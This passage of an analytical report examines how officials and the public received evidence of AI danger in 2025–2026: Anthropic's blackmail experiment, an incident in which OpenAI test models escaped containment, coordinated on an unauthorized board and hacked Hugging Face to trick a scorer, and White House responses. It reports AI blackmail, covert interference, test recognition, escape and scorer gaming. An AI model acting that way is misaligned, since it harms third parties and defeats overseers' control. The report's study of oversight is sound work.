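There is some evidence that Anthropic wanted a dramatic result. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers something "visceral enough to land with people". Some academics had suspected Anthropic of seeking publicity in 2025, well before Sacks spoke. Joseph Howley, a classicist at Columbia University, complained that the company was getting the breathless coverage it had hoped for.

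A company can want to persuade policymakers without wanting to burden its competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sincerely believed their warnings. Other critics accuse AI companies of using fear to avoid regulation, the opposite of the purpose Sacks described. IFP's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* (2026), an excerpt from a BBC article, describes the theory that fear persuades regulators to stand aside because it makes the companies look like the only ones who can build AI safely. If fear-mongering can explain pushing both for and against regulation, the accusation is not much help in judging whether an experiment is sound.

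Motive can still justify extra scrutiny, since an alarming report is weaker evidence if its source would have raised the alarm anyway. The Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human?* (2026) argues that AI safety researchers are under pressure to find danger because alarming findings attract funding and newspaper coverage. Many other scientists face a similar incentive. Anthropic published its code, so OpenAI and Google could rerun the scenario on their own models and dispute the figures.

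Without such a link to the evidence, an argument about motive can be used against anyone. A reader could dismiss Sacks's three criticisms because he is a venture capitalist with close ties to the technology industry, as easily as he dismissed Anthropic's warnings, even though two of them are largely correct and British government scientists had made similar points. The study has those flaws whether or not he looked for them because he already distrusted the company, which we can't tell from his statements.

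### Wording that made the result easier to dismiss

Anthropic put several of its caveats in the opening summary, but the first chart in its report showed only five models, all with blackmail rates of 79 percent or higher. The four models at 15 percent or lower appeared only in a later chart. The report also included a test in which models could let the executive die by canceling an emergency alert. Anthropic called that scenario "extremely contrived", and including it made the report easier to criticize.

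The company also described the models in language normally used for people. It wrote that they were "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions", a phrase that Summerfield and colleagues single out as going beyond the evidence. A skeptic can reject that claim by denying that a computer program has intentions, without discussing what the model did. The finding that Claude Opus 4 threatened the executive in 96 of 100 runs is much harder to dispute.

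Ordinary readers may care less about human-like descriptions of AI than critics do. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), American participants read neutral articles about AI with or without such descriptions. The wording made little or no difference to most of their opinions. A separate group of 97 people read warnings about AI, including text from Anthropic's blackmail report. Afterward, they saw AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing, but their answers about losing control of AI showed no clear change. The study did not test whether human-like wording makes a report of danger less believable, so it can't establish how Anthropic should have written its report. The loss of confidence in testing is still a concern for evaluators, who need readers to trust their future results.

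News coverage added errors of its own. Fortune (2025) noted that headlines about the system card said Claude "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". Fuller articles often gave the context. Fortune's first report, for example, explained that the scenario was "highly contrived" and left the model two options. But people who saw only a headline would have missed that context.

Other outlets misreported the numbers:

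- Harvey (2025), in *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be*, wrote that every major model tested had done so. Llama 4 Maverick did not do it in the main scenario, though it did in 12 percent of runs after a small change to the prompt. All 16 models did leak confidential documents at least once in a different experiment, which may have caused the confusion.
- VentureBeat gave a range of 65 to 96 percent for "leading" models, which left out the five lowest rates.
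- The Jerusalem Post reported misconduct in up to 96 percent of "tested scenarios". The figure was for 100 runs of a single scenario.

Supporters of the study made mistakes too. The LessWrong defense claimed that every model had a blackmail rate above 80 percent, when only five did. Each of these errors gives a hostile reader a true point to use against the result, and anyone who notices one may reasonably wonder what else is exaggerated.

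### How Anthropic reports such tests now

Lynch and colleagues answer several of these criticisms in advance in their 2026 follow-up. They state in the summary that the new cases are not real-world incidents. They also explain that they searched for failures and tailored some scenarios to particular models, so readers should not use the rates to rank models. They give margins of error and have published the transcripts.

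In one scenario, an AI agent objects to an experiment that its team plans to run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. By the researchers' method of calculating margins of error, the true rate for that scenario could be from about 34 to 74 percent. They counted secret interference separately from cases in which a model stepped in without permission but told the team. They also disclosed that Gemini had suggested it might be in a test in 12 of the 20 runs, so readers who object that the scenario is artificial are not revealing something the researchers hid.

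According to Lynch and colleagues, system cards for later Claude models have reported much better results on the original blackmail test. Those results need as much context as the 96 percent did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a rate near zero after Anthropic trained it on scenarios similar to the test, according to Kutasov and colleagues, but it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Sonnet 4.5 may also have recognized the test. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognizing an evaluation, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent. This is better evidence that suspecting a test affects behavior than the 2025 comparison, because the researchers changed those signs directly instead of relying on what the model wrote. A system card that reports a rate of zero should also disclose whether the developer trained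 the model on similar scenarios, and how the rate changes when the model is less able to recognize the test.

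## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models harmed a real company, whereas critics of Anthropic's blackmail experiment could reply that nothing had really happened because the executive in it was fictional. OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their usual safeguards and put them in an isolated environment with no direct internet access. Without any human directing them to, the models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data.

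Hardly any politician disputed that the break-in had occurred. Republicans and Democrats argued mainly about who was to blame and what to do about it. The harder questions about the evidence were how much OpenAI had disclosed and whether outsiders could check it.

### Who disclosed what, and when

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, said that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible, and it had notified law enforcement. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on July 19. The company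 connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and publicly took responsibility on July 21.

In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught its models in the act, when the discovery had taken about a week. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI had not noticed until after the FBI knew of the attack.

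People who knew OpenAI well were among those who quickly pressed it for more detail. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who wanted far more information so that others could learn from the incident. John Schulman, a co-founder who had left OpenAI, asked for a detailed transcript. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had praised OpenAI's cooperation on July 21. Four days later he called for "radical transparency" and $100 million in computing resources for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

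OpenAI added on July 28 that its models had also gained access to four accounts on other companies' services during the incident. It said the unreleased model it had mentioned a week earlier was a research prototype it had never planned to release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's update consisted of seven bullet points, while Hugging Face published a 23-page technical account at about the same time.

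The full reports came out on August 26, with 37 pages from OpenAI and 91 from outside researchers at METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of advanced AI. The outside researchers found that about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) had communicated through an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

OpenAI also admitted that one of its teams had noticed some of this behavior in late May. In the technical report, it wrote that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It accepted more of the blame in a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), where it wrote "should have" instead of "could have".

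The August reports also cast doubt on the popular explanation of the attack. OpenAI had written in July that its models broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to their test, and Lieu (2026) gave the same account in *AI is already too powerful* on August 14. But METR and Redwood told Fortune that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. The earlier explanation was once the best available, but a hostile reader can now correct communicators who still use it.

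### What outsiders could check

The outside review had narrow terms. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. Soon after OpenAI's first statement, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had publicly posted a list of 13 things to explore, so at least one of the reviewers OpenAI let in was already asking hard questions.

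Forlini writes that OpenAI limited the review to events between July 7 and July 13. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, gives the starting date as June 26. By either account, the reviewers could not investigate the first unauthorized messages in May or the days after July 13, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's own network.

On August 10, Casar asked OpenAI for its logs, and the company referred him to the published reports. Casar (2026) answered that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release. He noted that the reviewers could not rule out errors in their analysis, which they had done partly with AI. He also complained that neither report included the exact instructions OpenAI had given the models.

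The missing instructions matter most for judging the models' behavior. If OpenAI had urged them to try anything that might work, the attack would be less surprising than if it had told them to stay inside the test environment. Other researchers can rerun Anthropic's blackmail experiment with a different prompt, but they cannot do the same with this incident. OpenAI may have good reasons to withhold the full logs, which could contain working attack methods and other companies' private data, but those reasons apply much less to the instructions.

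None of this casts much doubt on the break-in itself, which Hugging Face detected independently and announced before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved. The doubts are about why the models acted as they did and how often OpenAI's models had done something similar before.

### Rogue models or a badly contained test

Hugging Face called the event an "intrusion" and referred to an "attacker". In its first headline, OpenAI described the two companies as partners addressing a "security incident", a standard industry term that also covers far more ordinary breaches. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" in the text but did not use the word "rogue".

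Journalists and politicians supplied the word "rogue". Scientific American used it in the headline *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, and the conservative blog Legal Insurrection used it in *Advanced OpenAI Model Goes Rogue and Hacks into Rival Firm’s AI System*. The conservative Washington Examiner wrote that the models had "accidentally hacked" Hugging Face.

Media researcher Johannes Klingebiel objected that talk of a rogue AI let OpenAI blame the model instead of its own experiment. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports his criticism and that of Marcus Hutchins, a security expert who called the company reckless for reducing safeguards, isolating the models poorly and not watching them closely enough. Klingebiel was wrong to attribute the word "rogue" to OpenAI, at least in its July statement. But he had a point about the emphasis, because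 the statement described what the models had done in much more detail than what the company had done wrong.

Hutchins views the incident as essentially the result of a badly configured test. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that this misses the point, even if a perfect setup would have contained the models. Poor containment explains how the models could reach another company, but not why they attacked it.

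OpenAI's August findings support both sides. The company described the models' actions as "misaligned", or contrary to what it had intended. It also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Some agents refused to take part, and a few wrote that the hacking was unethical. The word "rogue" leaves out the company's decision to reduce the safeguards. Readers told only of a "security incident" would not learn that no person ordered the attack. It would be more accurate and harder to dispute to write that OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into another company's systems without instructions to do so.

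### Reactions in both parties

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so in an emergency. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the intrusion as proof that the danger is no longer theoretical. Moran sounded less alarmed. He said that AI would and should keep advancing, and that "stewardship" meant keeping humans able to control it.

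The intrusion did not produce this alliance. The draft bill was dated July 13, before either company had disclosed anything (Virtualization Review, 2026). The sponsors had already decided to make their case, and the incident gave them a better example.

Other inquiries also came from both parties. Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, signed a letter asking OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Casar's letter of August 10 went further, calling for hearings and an investigation into whether OpenAI was at fault. In September, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that it had redacted important details from its report, a complaint similar to Casar's about the logs.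 Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal sent OpenAI a separate letter, Deccan Chronicle reported.

Critics on both sides also faulted the White House. Steve Bannon told Reuters, in an article carried by The Jerusalem Post, that there was "too cozy a relationship" between AI companies and government staff. He described himself as an opponent of the administrative state but said AI needed at least a basic regulatory framework. Amy Kremer, a Trump supporter who helped organize the rally before the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, accused the industry of building a moat around the White House. Democratic senator Ron Wyden said Trump had been "AWOL" because he thought the billionaires who own AI companies were on his side.

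Reuters found that technology companies and their executives had given more than $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and an allied political committee. Like Sacks's charge against Anthropic, the donations are a reason for closer scrutiny, but they do not show that the administration's response was wrong.

Conservative outlets mostly reported the incident as real and serious. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* gave a straightforward account, and Fox News published Lieu's op-ed. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026) quoted Casar before any other politician. *Hugging Face hack shows why we shouldn’t trust AI*, an opinion piece in the same outlet, predicted that "AI doomers" would use the incident to demand more oversight, and conceded that "they have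 a point". A week later, the Examiner published *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), which attacks the bill as bad policy inspired by science fiction, a criticism compatible with the earlier piece's concession.

People with very different aims could also cite the incident in support of them. Hugging Face had tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used a Chinese model. The Washington Examiner quoted an expert who blamed "overzealous" guardrails. Delangue took the incident as evidence for developing AI openly, although Hugging Face had said it was not arguing against safety measures.

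Some of the bluntest dismissals came from Bluesky, a social network whose users lean left. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, describes users who called the attack a marketing stunt or objected that software cannot have intentions. The second objection may be right, but Hugging Face was still broken into.

These examples show that a prominent conservative could accept the evidence, and even criticize a Republican White House over it, without seeming to join the other side. They do not measure public opinion, because Hawley and Bannon already distrusted the technology industry and a few articles cannot represent all conservative media.

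### The Engagious focus groups

Engagious, a research firm that runs focus groups, tested more directly how conservatives and liberals respond. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests in which participants turned a dial up or down as they listened, to show how they felt about each part of a message. The rounds took place on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, and both included conservative and liberal men and women.

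The first script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with a plain account of the Hugging Face intrusion. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that dangers participants had considered speculative now seemed real to them. Most had not heard of the intrusion, and many were horrified.

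Engagious recommends a message with four steps, which it says worked with men and women of both ideologies:

1. Problems people already see, such as lost jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and the loss of privacy.
2. The intrusion, as an example of an emerging problem.
3. Future dangers, including people using AI to cause catastrophes or control others, and AI itself threatening humans.
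4. Specific government measures, on the grounds that the leading companies are not taking safety seriously.

The script proposed six measures. The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, and companies would have to report worrying incidents and keep a way to shut their systems down in a crisis. The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips. States could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centers.

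In the first round, participants supported these measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Campaigners who want only the policies may therefore not need to persuade anyone that AI could be catastrophic. Getting people to believe a tester's finding about loss of control is harder than winning support for the policies.

Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation after hearing about present and future problems. In both rounds, they were more receptive to specific measures than to the general idea of "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. Conservatives were more concerned than liberals about China, and some of the conservative men feared that American rules would not restrain it. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

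Smaller changes to the script seemed to matter too. The claim that AI makes people dumber had failed because participants who used AI did not think it was happening to them. Its replacement, that AI is dehumanizing, scored much better, slightly more so with liberals. The second script also admitted that the dangers sounded like Hollywood science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. Engagious also tested an optimistic script, but participants doubted its promises about health, food and the economy, and did not see AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

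This is weak evidence that the intrusion caused the change. Engagious did not randomly assign people to scripts, and it changed several things at once. Removing Musk, Altman and Amodei might have helped by itself if conservatives disliked hearing from technology executives. People in a focus group also influence one another, so a few horrified participants could have swayed the rest.

Engagious does not report how many people took part or what they scored. If each group had ten members, each round would have included 20 conservatives. If 8 of 20 found the first script convincing and 12 of 20 the second, the rise would be 20 percentage points with a margin of error of about 30 points, so even an effect that looked large could be due to chance.

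Engagious also names no sponsor. It called one script "pro-safety" and the other "opposition", and set out to find how people's current worries could lead them to support regulation. An opponent could fairly say that a firm looking for a persuasive message was likely to report finding one. The results are a reasonable source of ideas for an experiment but a poor basis for predicting how the country would respond.

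### Why a real incident might persuade people

Even if the account of the intrusion did change minds, several differences from the executives' warnings could explain why, most obviously that the intrusion really happened. According to Fortune (2026), some security experts had long expected that only a real disaster, a "Three Mile Island for AI", would move the public. Because there was a real victim, critics can't fairly object that researchers made up the story.

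The account also gave listeners something to picture, an AI model breaking into a company, which a warning like "AI could be catastrophic" does not. But vividness is probably not enough, since plenty of people dismissed the blackmail story, which was just as vivid.

Recent news coverage doesn't explain much either, since most of Engagious's participants first heard of the intrusion during the session. It may still have helped that the story was new to them. By the time a legislature votes, people may have heard the story many times and picked up an argument against it.

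The remaining possibility is that people believed the story because the company responsible had admitted it. An admission against interest is a statement that damages the person who makes it. American courts allow some of these statements as evidence when they would normally exclude them as hearsay, on the theory that people seldom say such things unless they believe them. As with a tester's report, the admission's weight depends on how likely it would be if the story were false. Suppose a reader thinks OpenAI would publish the admission with probability 0.5 if the story were true and 0.01 if it were false. The admission then multiplies his odds that the story is true by 50. If he thinks the company enjoys looking dangerous and raises the second probability to 0.1, the admission multiplies those odds by only 5.

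Hutchins raised that suspicion, calling the July statement a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second. OpenAI had something to gain from announcing that its models had "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", but much less to gain from admitting in August that it had missed warnings since May, or that its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running on this test. The August admissions are therefore better evidence, though OpenAI was under some pressure to speak by then because Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement and members of Congress were asking questions.

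The best evidence that the intrusion was not a stunt is therefore Hugging Face's first announcement, made before it knew who was responsible. Its later statements are less independent because by then it was working with OpenAI and asking it for resources. A tester presenting the incident should cite Hugging Face's account for the break-in and OpenAI's admissions for the failures inside OpenAI. The tester should also mention the reduced safeguards, since readers who learn of them later may feel misled. The incident supports only part of Engagious's message. It shows that AI models can escape a test and attack a company without being told to, which makes worse outcomes more believable, but it does not show how likely those outcomes are.

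A randomized experiment could separate most of these explanations without telling participants anything false. Some participants could read Hugging Face's account and others OpenAI's admission, in a short or detailed version, while another group read about a staged test with a similar result. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment a year later to find out how much newness matters.

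## The White House response to AI warnings, April to September 2026

Most persuasion experiments study people who have no power over the policies they judge, unlike government officials, who also get private briefings and phone calls from lobbyists. In 2026 the Trump administration twice had to respond to warnings from the companies that build AI. In the spring it was worried enough about one new model's skill at cyberattacks to plan government testing. When the heads of several AI companies warned in September of wider dangers, including loss of control, and asked for slower AI development, Trump called the warning a hoax.

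### The administration's position in 2025

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Trump had already revoked an order by President Biden that told AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release. That June, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

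Most of this was opposition to regulation, and people can oppose regulation without rejecting any particular test result. But Platformer adds that Trump officials commonly thought fears about AI's abilities were greatly overstated, a belief that evidence could change.

### What Anthropic reported about Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found nearly all of these flaws, and worked out how to exploit many of them, without human guidance.

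Outsiders could check much of this. Anthropic described some of the flaws after the software's maintainers had fixed them. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that hid the details from hackers but would later prove that Anthropic had known them in April. People could assess this evidence without deciding whether the model had intentions or was playing a role, questions that had complicated the interpretation of the blackmail experiment. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called the project "a big deal, and really necessary" in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

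Anthropic also presented the finding as a matter of national security, and an official could accept both its argument and its immediate remedy without supporting a new rule. It named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of attacks, and argued that the new abilities gave the United States and its allies another reason to keep a decisive lead in AI. The remedy was to let 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations use Mythos to repair their own software.

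### How the evidence reached officials

Anthropic told Platformer that it had briefed senior officials, including staff at CAISI and the government's main cybersecurity agency, about Mythos before the public announcement. About a week before that announcement, Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies about AI security, according to a CNBC report relayed in Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* traces Vance's growing concern to a White House briefing on Mythos. Vance told the executives, "We all need to work together on this."

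On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the largest banks to the Treasury. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), some people familiar with the meeting took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the financial system and unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

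The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the two sides were fighting over the label in court. Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles nevertheless met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on April 17, Axios reported. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

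Officials took alarming evidence seriously even though it came from a company they distrusted, which counts against the idea that they judge evidence only by whom it helps. But they also had a reason to want the evidence to be true, because the administration was seeking wider government access to Mythos. The National Security Agency (NSA) was soon using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, so the government could also see for itself what Mythos could do.

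### The plan to review models before release

In May the New York Times reported that the administration was discussing a working group on AI oversight and possibly a formal government review of new models. Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their new models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs. Wiles publicly rebuked him, saying that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

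Officials drafted an order much weaker than a licensing requirement. Companies could choose to give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before releasing them to other partners, and the text ruled out mandatory approval. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, judged that the federal government could hardly have written a milder order.

Trump was to sign the executive order on May 21. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already on their way. Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks had earlier indicated he would not oppose the plan. Sacks then told Trump that voluntary testing would work like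 a license in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. An unnamed source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the AI executive order was "just something doomers wanted" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the second remark to Sacks, but Axios did not.

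Twelve days later, Trump signed a nearly identical order. The main change was to give the government up to 30 days with a model instead of 90. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the administration later finalized the details of the voluntary scheme.

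Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called the order a major change from the earlier hands-off approach. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that it did "almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought it could give officials control over much more than security.

The change was also narrow. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA tests models' "advanced cyber capabilities" to decide which ones are covered. A model that deceived its operators but was bad at hacking would not be covered. The administration had accepted evidence about one kind of misuse, but that did not commit it to any view on loss of control.

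The White House also went much further than a voluntary test. Later in June, it used export control law to ban two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

### The September dispute over slowing down

On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling on companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI. He warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He called for outside evaluators at AI companies, shared safety standards among democratic governments, and negotiations with China. Anthropic would accept the evaluators whatever its rivals did. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that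 he also asked for an antitrust exemption so that competitors could coordinate on safety.

Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei's concerns the same day. Altman also said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns.

Trump answered the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he blamed "negative forces", which he did not identify, for making claims about things that would not happen. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, and he wanted to keep the lead over China. He said "we can put guardrails" but gave no specifics, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). On September 14 he called the idea of a robot takeover a hoax during a phone call with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference. He also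 wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president.

Trump made one argument about the source of the warnings, asking on social media when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Speaking against one's own interests usually adds credibility, as with OpenAI's admissions in August, but Trump treated it as a reason for suspicion.

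Sacks suggested that the companies might have a hidden interest in a slowdown. He wrote that they could face enormous lawsuits if their products enabled a serious cyberattack, and he again accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals. If he was right, the companies were not acting against their own interests when they called for a slowdown, and the call deserves no extra credibility on that account. The danger could still be real, and Sacks did not quite claim that it was invented. He acknowledged that he could not see what the companies saw in their laboratories, and said he would support their decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but he objected to involving the government.

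### Disagreement among Republicans

House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium on the grounds that China would overtake the United States, but he wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer. Unlike Trump, he did not call the danger unreal in the remarks NPR reported.

Other Republicans wanted more than the White House was offering. Days before the canceled ceremony in May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters urged the president to make testing mandatory. Inside the administration, Bessent was reportedly among those who wanted the order signed. Semafor reports that some of Vance's staff sided with the order's opponents, even though Vance had been one of the first officials to worry about Mythos. Some officials on the president's economic council also sided with the opponents, although Hassett, the council's director, had earlier proposed licensing.

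Republicans outside the White House also disagreed. Trump officials pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety bills. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) explained Trump's order by noting that AI models could find unknown flaws and carry out complex attacks with little human help. Hawley, Moran and Ogles had already responded to the Hugging Face intrusion with investigations or a bill. An evaluator who treated Trump's September remarks as the Republican position would misjudge many of the officials most likely to read a report.

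### Two warnings that differed in several ways

Much besides the type of evidence was different in September, so the White House's responses don't establish that it accepts evidence of misuse and rejects evidence of loss of control.

| | Spring 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Hackers using AI for cyberattacks | Loss of control, along with cyberattacks and bioterrorism |
| Evidence | Software flaws that others could check | A forecast for the next six to 12 months, after several real incidents |
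| Remedy | Voluntary government access before release | A joint slowdown, outside evaluators and talks with China |
| How officials first heard | Mostly private briefings | A public essay and social media posts |
| Trump's response | Postponed an order, then signed a weaker one | Rejected the slowdown and denied the danger |

The evidence alone might justify some of the difference. Without any political motive, a reasonable official could accept evidence of a flaw that engineers had found and repaired, but doubt a prediction about swarms of agents. Doubting that inference would not justify calling the warning a hoax, especially two months after OpenAI's models had escaped a test and attacked another company.

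### Disliking the solution and denying the problem

One psychological explanation for the contrast is "solution aversion", the idea that people deny a problem because they dislike what they would have to do about it. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay of Duke University tested it in *Solution Aversion* (2014). In their best-known experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a scientific statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. Some then read about a regulatory solution, such as a tax on emissions, and others read about a free-market solution, such as profitable green technology.

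Among Republicans, 22 percent of those who read about regulation thought temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement predicted, compared with 55 percent of those who read about the free market. Democrats' answers did not depend on which solution they read about. But liberals showed a pattern similar to the Republicans' on crime. Participants who favored gun control played down how often violent home break-ins happen when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

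These experiments were small by the standards of later persuasion research, and a 33-point difference is suspiciously large. If beliefs follow a bell curve, moving from 22 to 55 percent takes a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations. The much larger geoengineering experiment by Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues tested a similar idea and found a shift of only 0.17 among the people most skeptical of climate risks. The two experiments measured different things, but the comparison suggests the real effect is modest.

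Risa Palm, Toby Bolsen and Justin Kingsland found further support in *Don't Tell Me What to Do* (2020), an experiment with nearly 2,000 Americans. Messages asking people to change their own behavior made them trust climate scientists less and doubt that climate change was speeding up. Messages about policies that would mostly affect others were less likely to do so. None of these studies directly replicates the 2014 experiment, but they all found that an unwelcome remedy can reduce belief in the problem.

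Distrust could produce the same results even if people had no wish to deny the problem. A Republican who sees a climate forecast next to a proposed tax may suspect that the forecaster exaggerated to justify the tax. Sacks's accusations against Anthropic follow this logic. The two explanations call for different responses, because a forecaster with no stake in the tax might reassure the suspicious reader but would not persuade someone who rejects the forecast because they dislike the tax.

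The White House case only roughly fits solution aversion. Officials accepted the danger with a mild remedy, while Trump denied the one with a burdensome remedy. But in May he balked even at the mild remedy, citing China. He did not dispute what Mythos could do, although solution aversion predicts that he would. In June the administration imposed a drastic remedy, a ban on two Anthropic models, because it believed the evidence. It may have found this easier because the ban hurt a company it was already fighting.

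According to Stanciuc, Trump dismissed fears of extinction on September 10, two days before Amodei's essay. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the government in July to prepare ways of pacing AI development, so he may already have disliked the idea of a slowdown, or he may have thought extinction unlikely.

Campbell and Kay measured what people privately believed, or at least what they reported in a survey. A president also uses public statements to bargain, so Trump could take the danger seriously and still call it a hoax to discourage Congress from acting.

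### Lobbying, staff, elections and China

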